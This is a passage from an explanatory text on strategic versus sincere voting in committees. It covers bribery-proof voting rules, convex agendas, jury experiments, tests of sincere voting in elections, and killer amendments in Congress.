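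A plain bribe of one cent for each yes vote, with no bonus for pivotal votes, stops sincere voting from being an equilibrium. If all three neighbours voted no, any of them could switch to yes and collect the cent, and the sale would still be one vote short. The game then has four equilibria in which nobody randomises. The bribe does not guarantee that the developer wins, because in three of these equilibria only one neighbour votes yes and the sale fails, while in the fourth all three vote yes and it passes.

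The developer who uses plain bribes must fully compensate two neighbours to make voting yes a dominant strategy for a majority, which costs about 20,000 dollars. The cost is the same if the ballot is secret and the developer can pay only according to the outcome.

### Protecting a committee from bribes

Costs attached to votes can also protect a committee. Suppose each neighbour would lose a further amount d by voting yes, whatever the outcome, because of conscience or the anger of people they represent. Writing L for the loss from the sale, Dal Bó shows that the cheapest way to buy the committee now costs

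min{3d, 2(L + d)}.

The developer can either pay all three neighbours d and promise each a bonus of L for a pivotal vote, a bonus that again never has to be paid, or pay two of them in full. With L = 10,000 and d = 500, the first method costs 1,500 dollars, which is 50,000 times as much as before but still a small fraction of what the neighbours lose.

A secret ballot prevents the developer from rewarding pivotal votes, which raises the price to 20,000 dollars. But if d comes entirely from public anger, a secret ballot also removes d. In this example, an open vote is more expensive to buy only if d exceeds about 6,667 dollars. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is best when voters care mainly about the outcome, as in general elections, while open voting may suit legislators who must answer to constituents.

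Dal Bó also considers letting the neighbours adopt a unanimity rule by secret vote, after they hear the offers but before they vote on the sale. The three-cent purchase then fails, because the neighbours would first adopt unanimity, which makes each of them pivotal. If any one neighbour can impose unanimity, the sale goes through only when the developer gains more than the neighbours lose. If adopting unanimity takes all three votes, the developer can block it by fully compensating one neighbour.

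### A second round after a costly delay

A later vote can weaken the incentive to vote sincerely in an earlier one. Bolle considers a lower house whose bills need the approval of an upper house. A member who would gain 10 from a bill should be willing to accept a cost of 1 to pass it. But if the upper house has only a 5% chance of approving the bill, passing it in the lower house is worth 0.5 to her, which is less than the cost, so she should follow the party line even if she is pivotal.

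Later votes can cause problems even when individual ballots carry no such costs. Suppose three voters choose between a and b, and each values a at 10 and b at 0. In the first round, an option wins only if all three vote for it. If they disagree, they choose by simple majority in a second round, and each loses 1 because of the delay.

One equilibrium is for all three to vote for b in both rounds. In the second round, nobody can change the result alone. In the first, a voter who switched to a would only delay b's win and get −1 instead of 0. This equilibrium is *subgame-perfect*, meaning the plans are also an equilibrium in the second round if the voters reach it.

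Excluding dominated votes only in the first round does not remove this equilibrium. A first-round vote for b is not dominated, because it is the best choice if the other two vote for b and will do so again. The modeller can instead exclude dominated plans for the whole game. A plan to vote for b in the second round is dominated, so a would win there. A voter who expected a unanimous first-round vote for b could then switch, accept the delay and end up with 9.

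This eliminates b, but a wasteful equilibrium remains. One voter chooses a in the first round, the other two choose b, and all three choose a in the second. Everyone receives 9 when they could have had 10. Neither of the two who voted for b can avoid the delay by switching alone, and if the one who voted for a switched, b would win.

*Sequentially weakly undominated equilibrium* is solved backwards from the last vote, which excludes this outcome. Once a is certain to win in the second round, the first round has these payoffs.

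| First-round votes of the other two | She votes a | She votes b |
|---|---|---|
| Both for a | 10 | 9 |
| One for each | 9 | 9 |
| Both for b | 9 | 0 |

Voting for a is now never worse than voting for b and sometimes better, so all three voters choose a immediately. This argument requires the loss from delay to be small. If the loss were 12, a voter who expected the others to choose b would receive −2 by voting for a and 0 by voting for b. A unanimous first-round vote for b would then be an equilibrium in which every voter would lose by switching, and working backwards would not rule it out. Each option can be chosen early or late, so there are in effect four outcomes instead of two.

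A related refinement, *Markov trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, allows for a small chance of error at each ballot. With the delay cost of 1, every voter then has a reason to choose a in both rounds.

The Markov requirement is that votes may depend on past events only if those events still affect what the voters can gain. Suppose nine trustees must choose unanimously between two museum wings, A and B, and all prefer A to B and B to nothing. Unanimous votes for A and for B are both stable. Before choosing, the trustees vote on whether to close the museum's café, though none of them wants it closed. They might all vote to close it because each expects the board to choose A if the café vote is unanimous and B otherwise. The Markov requirement rules this out because the café votes don't affect what the trustees can gain from either wing.

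### Agendas on which sincere voting is safe

Legislatures often choose among several options through a series of votes, each between two sets of remaining options. At each stage, a sincere voter supports the set that contains her favourite. If both sets contain it, she compares them by her next favourite, and so on. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, identify when sincere voting is an equilibrium even if voters know nothing about one another's preferences.

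They assume that the options lie along a line and that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose three trustees are choosing a small, medium or large wing by simple majority. The first prefers small to medium and medium to large; the second prefers medium to large and large to small; and the third prefers large to medium and medium to small.

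If the trustees first choose between small and medium, and then put the winner against large, sincere voting selects medium. But the third trustee can gain by voting for small in the first round. Small then wins that round and loses to large, because the second trustee likes small least. If the trustees instead begin with small against large and put the winner against medium, medium wins however the third trustee votes in the first round.

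The first agenda fails because supporting small in the opening vote lets small and large remain available but eliminates the medium wing between them. Kleiner and Moldovanu call an agenda *convex* if neither outcome of any vote leaves such a gap. In practice, this means voting on the extremes first.

A voter may still manipulate a non-convex agenda when preferences are private, but doing so risks a worse outcome. Suppose the third trustee values large at 1, medium at v and small at 0. If one colleague likes small best and the other likes medium best, eliminating medium leads to large or small, depending on which of those the second colleague prefers. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the manipulation is worthwhile when v is no more than 1/2. In Kleiner and Moldovanu's example, such voting is part of an equilibrium that sometimes rejects the *Condorcet winner*, the option that would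 beat every other in a two-way majority vote.

The thresholds must also fit the agenda. Suppose the trustees first accept or reject the small wing and, if they reject it, choose between medium and large. Small needs two votes, but medium needs all three, so large wins if anyone votes against medium. One trustee ranks the wings medium, small, large, while one of her colleagues wants small and the other wants large. If she votes sincerely against small, it fails, and the trustee who wants large then blocks medium. She would do better to vote for small, which would then pass.

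Reversing the thresholds solves this. If small needs three votes and medium needs two, she is pivotal in the first vote only when both colleagues like small best. They will then support medium over large, so she can safely reject small. Kleiner and Moldovanu's *monotonicity* condition requires, roughly, that a more extreme option be at least as hard to adopt as a moderate one on the same side. A constant threshold satisfies it. Nebraska's rules for local property taxes follow the same principle. Increases in line with consumer prices need a simple majority, increases of up to 5% need three-quarters, and anything larger needs a referendum.

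The proof depends on what a pivotal voter can infer. Suppose each vote divides the remaining options into a left group and a right group that don't overlap, and a voter's favourite is in the left group, which needs T + 1 votes to win. She is pivotal only if exactly T colleagues vote left. Let k be the rightmost option in the left group. Because her preferences are single-peaked, she prefers k to every option in the right group.

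If the left group wins, any later move to the left of k will need at least T + 1 votes. At most T of her colleagues can want such a move, so it cannot succeed without her, and she can always secure k. Voting left therefore gives her an outcome at least as good as k, which she could not get if the right group won. Kleiner and Moldovanu extend the theorem to agendas in which the two sides of a vote share some options. They also show that no group can gain by departing from sincere voting, and that the Condorcet winner is chosen if every vote uses simple majority.

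Sincere voting is still not a dominant strategy. Suppose the trustee's two colleagues both voted for small and, if it failed, both voted for large. She would then do better to support small. Her sincere vote is a best reply because single-peaked colleagues who vote sincerely would never behave this way. In other equilibria, everyone always votes left, whatever they prefer. Kleiner and Moldovanu exclude these by requiring that every voter's ballot depend on their preferences at every stage.

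These conditions allow a different solution for the nine trustees who split five to four between wings A and B. At T = 6 they ended up with no wing, the outcome they all like least. Suppose they instead vote yes or no on A and then, if A fails, yes or no on B. This agenda meets both conditions. Five vote for A, which fails, and all nine then vote for B. The museum gets a wing even though everyone votes sincerely, and the same would happen under unanimity. But only the minority prefers B to A, and putting B first would have produced A. The trustees no longer have to coordinate, but whoever sets the order determines which wing is built.

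Kleiner and Moldovanu cite a 2000 survey in which 15 national parliaments and the European Parliament vote on the most extreme option first, while nine national legislatures use other rules. When members of the United States Congress choose among a bill, an amended bill and the status quo, the status quo always enters at the last stage. The agenda is not convex if the status quo is the extreme option, as it often would be when both versions of the bill move policy in the same direction.

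### When members choose what to vote on

The way members choose the proposals on an agenda may also encourage sincere voting. *Sophisticated sincerity* (Austen-Smith, 1987) studies members who know one another's preferences, propose the alternatives themselves and vote on them as amendments. Their strategic votes look the same as sincere ones, so an observer could not tell from the ballots alone whether the members had looked ahead.

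*Voting with Random Proposers* reaches a similar result for a procedure that draws each proposer at random. Policies are numbers from 0 to 1, and each voter wants the final policy to be as close as possible to their own ideal. In each round, the proposal faces the previous winner under simple majority, and only the last winner takes effect.

Suppose the voters' ideals are evenly spread from 0 to 1, with median 0.5, the current policy is 0, and there are two rounds. Each voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and their ideal. If the current policy survives the first round, the second proposer can pass their own ideal, wherever it lies, and a voter whose ideal is 0 has an expected loss of 1/3. If the first round adopts 0.5, nothing can beat it in the second, and the same voter loses only 1/4. Even the most extreme proposer therefore does best by proposing 0.5.

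Voters who look ahead all support this proposal, because it removes the risk in the second round. Sincere voters compare only 0 and 0.5, so the quarter of them with ideals below 0.25 vote against it. The proposal wins either way. The paper proves that sincere and strategic voting give the same winner in every round when proposers follow its equilibrium strategy, though many ballots may differ.

If preferences are very lopsided, an extreme proposer may prefer to gamble on the next proposer being extreme too. The gamble is less likely to succeed when there are more rounds. Under the paper's assumptions about the distribution of preferences, the median policy wins within six rounds with more than 96.8% probability. The proof relies on an electorate so large that no single ballot matters and everyone knows the median. In a small committee, a proposal or a tally could reveal something about the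 members' preferences, which would give them another reason to vote with the next round in mind.

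## Evidence on whether voters are sincere

When one proposal faces the status quo, the evidence is public and the act of voting brings no gain or loss, a sincere voter and a strategic voter who avoids dominated votes cast the same ballot. Researchers therefore can't tell from sincere ballots in such votes whether voters took their colleagues into account. The two kinds of voter can vote differently only if a strategic voter has a reason to depart from her preference, such as private signals, a third possible outcome or a payoff attached to the ballot itself.

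To tell whether a vote is sincere, a researcher has to know what the voter prefers. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set preferences by paying people for particular outcomes. Elsewhere, researchers usually have to infer preferences, often from other votes by the same people. An insincere ballot may also be a mistake rather than a strategic choice.

### Nine voters and two jars

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, tested the condition that a threshold must suit the evidence when signals are private. At the University of Pittsburgh, 216 students voted in groups of nine for 20 rounds, with new groups each round. A computer assigned each group a red jar, in which 90% of the balls were red, or a blue jar, in which 60% were blue. Each member privately drew one ball and put it back, then voted on which jar the group had. If the majority was right, every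 member earned a dollar.

In the compulsory version, everyone had to vote, so T = 4. A voter deciding alone should vote for the colour of her ball, since a red ball makes the red jar 69% likely and a blue ball makes the blue jar 86% likely. But if all nine voters did this, a voter with a red ball would be pivotal only when the other eight had drawn four red balls and four blue. That split is about 51 times as likely with the blue jar, while her red ball is only 2.25 times as likely with the red jar, so she should vote blue. In the equilibrium where voters with the same colour of ball use the same strategy, those with red balls vote blue 15.6% of the time and those with blue balls always vote blue.

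In two other versions, members could abstain, and the majority of votes cast decided the outcome. In one of these, anyone who abstained received a bonus of up to ten cents, so voting had a cost. It is then consistent with theory for everyone who votes to vote sincerely.

| Version | Predicted insincere votes, red ball | Observed, red ball | Observed, blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 15.6% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
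| Voluntary, free | 0% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Voluntary, with a cost | 0% | 4.4% | 3.8% |

Voters with blue balls never had a strategic reason to vote red, so the last column roughly measures error. Under compulsory voting, the rate for red balls is well above that, and the difference between the compulsory and voluntary versions is statistically significant, so some voters were evidently responding to the rules.

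Most students were not responding as much as they should have. At the average voting rates observed in the compulsory version, when a voter with a red ball was pivotal, the jar was still more than twice as likely to be blue as red. She would have gained about 3.5 cents a round by always voting blue, yet about nine in ten votes by people with red balls were red. The students may not have noticed such small losses. Groups in this version chose the right jar 85.6% of the time, compared with the 90.3% that theory predicts and the 86.6% expected from nine sincere voters. The experiment had only 160 group decisions, too few to distinguish these figures reliably.

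When voting is voluntary, a member with a red ball can abstain and leave the decision to those with blue balls, whose evidence is stronger. Some did abstain, but fewer than predicted. When voting was free, 71% of members with red balls voted, compared with a predicted 54%, and 94% of those with blue balls voted. When voting had a cost, turnout fell to 41% among those with red balls and 70% among those with blue balls.

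Allowing abstention cannot restore sincerity in this way on a committee with a fixed threshold, because abstaining there has the same effect as voting against. For such a committee, the results from compulsory voting are the relevant ones, but the participants were strangers who knew exactly how reliable each other's evidence was, which trustees or directors rarely know.

### Unanimous juries

Voters have a stronger reason to vote against their signals under a unanimity rule, as the earlier calculation for three jurors showed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) compared unanimity with simple majority in juries of three and six. The jurors' signals were equally accurate in both directions, so sincere voting was an equilibrium under simple majority but not under unanimity. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, between 30% and 50% of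 participants under unanimity voted against their signal.

In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' results, individual votes roughly matched the theory's predictions, but verdicts did not. In equilibrium, unanimity should have led to more convictions of innocent defendants than simple majority, but it led to fewer. Çelebi and Penczynski's *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions* compares the predicted rates of wrongful conviction under unanimity, 16% with three jurors and 21% with six, with the actual rates of 19% and 3%.

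Individual votes can nearly match the equilibrium prediction while verdicts differ greatly from it, because the probability of a unanimous conviction is the product of the jurors' individual probabilities of voting to convict. If signals are correct two-thirds of the time, a juror who sees "innocent" in the six-person equilibrium votes to convict with probability 0.66. When the defendant is innocent, each juror therefore votes to convict with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.66 = 0.77, and all six do so with probability 0.77⁶, or about 21%. If jurors who saw "innocent" voted to convict only 40% of the time, each juror's probability would be 0.6, and the probability of a unanimous conviction would be about 5%. The verdicts of a committee that requires unanimity therefore depend heavily on how many of its members vote sincerely.

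Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the votes and the verdicts with *quantal response equilibrium*. In this model, people choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes err, and they expect others to err too. It is less demanding than Nash equilibrium and fits the finding that the Pittsburgh students mostly ignored a gain of a few cents.

### What the jurors were thinking

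Ward (2019) notes in *Essays in Experimental Economics* that if votes in these experiments match the theory, this implies that people can work out what to infer from being pivotal. But a vote against the signal is weak evidence of that reasoning, because someone voting at random may also vote against the signal. Çelebi and Penczynski therefore recorded participants' reasoning as well as their votes. Their 96 participants at the University of Mannheim played in pairs, with each pair acting as one juror, and sent written messages that two assistants later classified. Juries of three or six had to guess the colour of an urn from which each juror had drawn one ball, and a verdict of red required unanimity. Every juror earned €2 for a correct verdict and 20 cents for a wrong one.

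In one treatment, the jurors drew balls without replacement. With three jurors, the red urn held two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn held two blue and one red. A juror who draws a blue ball should vote red. If the urn is blue, one of the others also has a blue ball and, if sincere, will vote blue, which is enough for a blue verdict. If the urn is red, both of the others have red balls, and only her vote can make the verdict wrong. One participant explained, "if anyone else takes blue it'll be blue anyway".

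In the other treatment, the jurors replaced the balls, so there were more combinations to consider and the same conclusion was harder to reach.

Of the reasons that the assistants could classify, 49% were sincere, such as that the urn was probably the colour of the ball drawn. Another 29% were strategic, taking account of how sincere colleagues would vote, and 2% went a step further. About 21% were in effect random, including "Turtles like red". Reasons matched votes closely. Participants who reasoned sincerely voted red after a blue ball between 3% and 9% of the time, depending on the treatment, while those who reasoned strategically did so at least 91% of the time.

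The table compares how often people voted red after drawing a blue ball with the share of people Çelebi and Penczynski classify as effectively strategic after reading the voters' reasons.

| Jurors | Balls replaced? | Equilibrium prediction | Observed insincere votes | Effectively strategic voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 50% | 46% | 35% |
| 6 | No | 71% | 55% | 34% |
| 3 | Yes | 32% | 32% | 24% |
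| 6 | Yes | 66% | 36% | 18% |

In the third row, the observed votes match the equilibrium exactly, but only about three-quarters of the insincere votes came from strategic reasoning. In the fourth row, only half of them did. A researcher who saw only the ballots would have overestimated strategic voting in every treatment. The average depth of reasoning was also significantly lower in the larger juries, although the theory requires more insincere voting in them.

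These proportions exclude the 215 of 744 cases in which participants wrote nothing. Having to explain themselves to a partner may also make people think harder than they would alone. Still, it seems safe to conclude that voters in the same committee reason in different ways, and that fewer reason strategically when the problem is complicated.

### When voters can learn from one another

If sincere voting fails because evidence is private, sharing the evidence should help. In an experiment that Bhattacharya and colleagues summarise, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let participants talk freely before voting, and some of their juries had conflicting preferences. Without discussion, people voted strategically and their behaviour varied with the voting rule. Discussion reduced the differences between rules and led to better decisions, as one would expect if talking made the evidence nearly public. However,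 people can also use discussion to agree on how to vote, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing evidence.

When jurors vote in sequence, later voters see the earlier ballots but not the signals behind them. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports experiments in which juries voted either all at once or in sequence, under unanimity and under majority rule. Theorists had shown that the surprising predictions about unanimous juries also hold when jurors vote in sequence, but in the experiments behaviour differed significantly between the two procedures. A committee that votes in sequence may therefore behave differently from one that votes all at once, even if the same equilibria exist under both procedures.

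People can also struggle when equilibrium play should be easy. Kawamura and Vlaseros consider the experimental evidence on committees largely consistent with theory, but they cite their own 2017 finding that participants had difficulty playing an equilibrium even under simple majority. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, Ladha and colleagues (2003) found that people followed their signals less often when deciding alone than when voting in a group. Someone deciding alone has no other voters to respond to, so departures from the signal in that setting cannot have been strategic.

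The way a voting rule is described can also affect the outcome. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe compared unanimity with a majority rule that gives members a veto in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*. The strategic model predicted behaviour fairly well, but some results seemed to require a mixture of strategic and sincere voters. Fully strategic voters should vote the same way under two descriptions of the same rule, whereas the mixture implied that the framing of the veto rule would affect the outcome. The data strongly supported a framing effect.

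### Three outcomes in the laboratory

The experiments most similar to the museum's choice between two wings are those on a *divided majority*. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* studies plurality elections in which a majority has imperfect information about which of two options, A and B, is better. A minority backs a third option, C, which everyone in the majority considers worse than both.

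If the minority always votes for C, its size sets a threshold, as Buckley's vote did in New York. With nine majority voters and six supporters of C, A or B needs seven votes to win outright. If the nine each vote on their own evidence and split five to four, C wins. If they all vote for A, they defeat C but don't use what they know about B.

Both kinds of behaviour can be equilibria under plurality, and both appeared in the laboratory. Participants therefore did not always vote for the option they thought best, or always unite. In a later version of the study, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2015) report that individuals and groups behaved consistently with strategic voting. They also found substantial gains from *approval voting*, which lets people vote for as many options as they like, so a majority voter can support both A and B against C.

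These experiments show that some people will give up a sincere vote to avoid the worst outcome. They are weaker evidence about the trustees, who know which wing they want and disagree about it. Members of the divided majority all want the same option once they know the facts, so none has to accept a second choice for a colleague's benefit. The trustees may find it harder to agree on who should switch.

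### Could an election refute sincere voting?

Election surveys record how people voted but not how they would rank the candidates on a common scale. Degan and Merlo (2007), in *Do Voters Vote Sincerely?*, ask when such data could contradict sincere voting. They place candidates and voters in an ideological space and call a vote sincere if it goes to the candidate nearest the voter.

Data from a single election can never contradict the hypothesis that voters sincerely choose the candidate closest to their own ideological position, however many candidates there are. Whichever candidate a person chose, some ideological position is closer to that candidate than to any other, and the person might hold it.

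When people vote in several elections on the same day, their combined votes can be inconsistent with sincere voting. Suppose ideology runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The candidates for president are at −0.4 and 0.5, so sincere voters to the left of the midpoint, 0.05, choose the Democrat. The candidates for the House of Representatives are at −0.2 and 0.6, so the midpoint there is 0.2. A sincere voter at 0.1 chooses the Republican for president and the Democrat for the House. But nobody can sincerely choose the Democrat for president and the Republican for the House, since that would require a position both below 0.05 and above 0.2.

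In general, with m elections and k ideological dimensions, some combination of votes is sure to contradict sincere voting if m is greater than k. If each election has two candidates, the number of combinations that sincere voting can explain is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k),

out of 2ᵐ. Degan and Merlo applied the test to seven American presidential election years between 1972 and 2000. They took votes from a national survey and most candidates' positions from NOMINATE, a set of scores that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal estimated from votes in Congress. The last column below gives the proportion of people who would pass if they tossed a coin in each race, assuming that the candidates' positions are known and that sincere voting can explain as many combinations as the formula allows.

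| Races | Dimensions | Voters | Consistent with sincere voting | Coin-tossers who would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and House | 1 | 6,239 | 96.7% | 75% |
| President and House, plus Senate where there was a race | 1 | 6,239 | 92.2% | 60% |
| President, House and Senate | 2 | 3,699 | 99.7% | 87.5% |

The 99.7% result is the least impressive of the three, because with two dimensions sincere voting rules out only one combination in eight. Even in the first row, anyone who votes for the same party throughout passes automatically, provided each Democrat is to the left of the Republican opponent. On average, only 24% of voters split their votes between parties, so the 3.3% who fail are about one in seven of the voters who could fail. Degan and Merlo also did not know the positions of some losing candidates, and in those cases they counted a vote as consistent if any plausible position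 would explain it.

They say that this is not a test of sincere against strategic voting. In a two-candidate race, a strategic voter who cares only about that race votes for the nearer candidate, as a sincere voter would. Some theories explain split votes as a strategic attempt by moderates to balance a president of one party with a Congress of the other. But a moderate who simply preferred one party's candidate for president and the other's for Congress could cast the same ballot.

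An earlier paper, Degan and Merlo's *Do Citizens Vote Sincerely (If They Vote at All)?* (2004), gives a very different impression. It fits a fuller model, which also covers the decision to abstain, to similar data. The paper estimates that 82% to 93% of citizens were sincere, depending on the year, and that sincere voting explains only about a fifth of split tickets. It classes the remaining citizens as "contrarian", a category for whatever the model of sincere behaviour doesn't explain.

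The 2007 test checks whether any ideological position could explain a person's votes, and allows each person a different one. The 2004 model estimates how positions are distributed in the population, on a single dimension, along with how much people know about the candidates. So a vote that some sincere voter could cast may still be too common for the 2004 model to explain. Neither figure can be applied to a committee, where nobody runs for office and one vote has a real chance of deciding the result.

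### Strategic votes in Congress

A legislature is closer to the theory because it has a known number of members and a fixed rule, and it publishes every member's votes. Members also have a well-known opportunity to vote strategically on a *killer amendment*, which changes a bill so that a majority no longer wants it.

Suppose nine trustees decide by simple majority whether to add a donor's name to the plan for a new wing, and then whether to build it. Four want the wing with the name, but would accept it without. Two want the wing only without the name. Three don't want the wing, and also dislike the name. If everyone votes sincerely, the name fails by five votes to four and the wing passes by six to three. But if the three opponents of the wing vote for the name, the name passes by seven to two. The two trustees who want the wing only without the name then vote against the wing, and it fails.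 The four who like the name could prevent this by voting against it. Someone who knew the trustees' preferences could see that either group had voted insincerely.

Wilkerson looked for strategic voting on 76 alleged killer amendments in the 103rd and 104th Congresses (1993 to the start of 1997), using NOMINATE scores to measure members' preferences. He found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare, and he could not attribute any bill's defeat to the adoption of the amendment. Researchers have also found few convincing examples of strategic voting among the about 37,000 roll calls of the first 100 Congresses.

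One explanation for the rarity of strategic votes is that people who draft a bill and know roughly what members want can write a version that a majority will support against any likely amendment. Sincere voting is then enough to pass the bill, and strategic members gain nothing by voting differently. If so, strategic votes are rare because members have few opportunities to benefit from them, and their rarity is not evidence that members would ignore such an opportunity. Members of a small committee that votes on whatever someone proposes at the meeting are likely to have more of these opportunities.

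Preferences are also hard to measure. NOMINATE scores come from roll-call votes, so the score of a member who regularly voted strategically would partly reflect those votes, and the member would look more sincere than they were. Clinton and Meirowitz (2003) argue that a test of a theory of legislative voting should use estimates that are consistent with that theory, and they set out which parts of such a test are assumptions and which are predictions. Wilkerson's scores cover many issues, so a few strategic votes on one bill are less likely to distort them, but they could not reveal habitual strategic voting.

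Members at both ends of the ideological range sometimes vote together against those in the middle. They may be voting strategically, hoping that defeating a compromise will lead to something better. They may equally want to show their supporters that they refuse to compromise, in which case they get a payoff from how they vote, whatever the outcome.

Such payoffs may be common. Gray and Jenkins (2022), in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, point out that many recorded votes each year concern symbolic resolutions, procedure without policy content, or bills that cannot become law. A member has no influence on policy in such a vote, so even a small reward from the party or the public can determine how the member votes. The vote may then match or depart from the member's policy preference for reasons unrelated to how colleagues vote. These votes are a poor guide to whether members vote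 sincerely on a committee that meets in private and whose decisions take effect.
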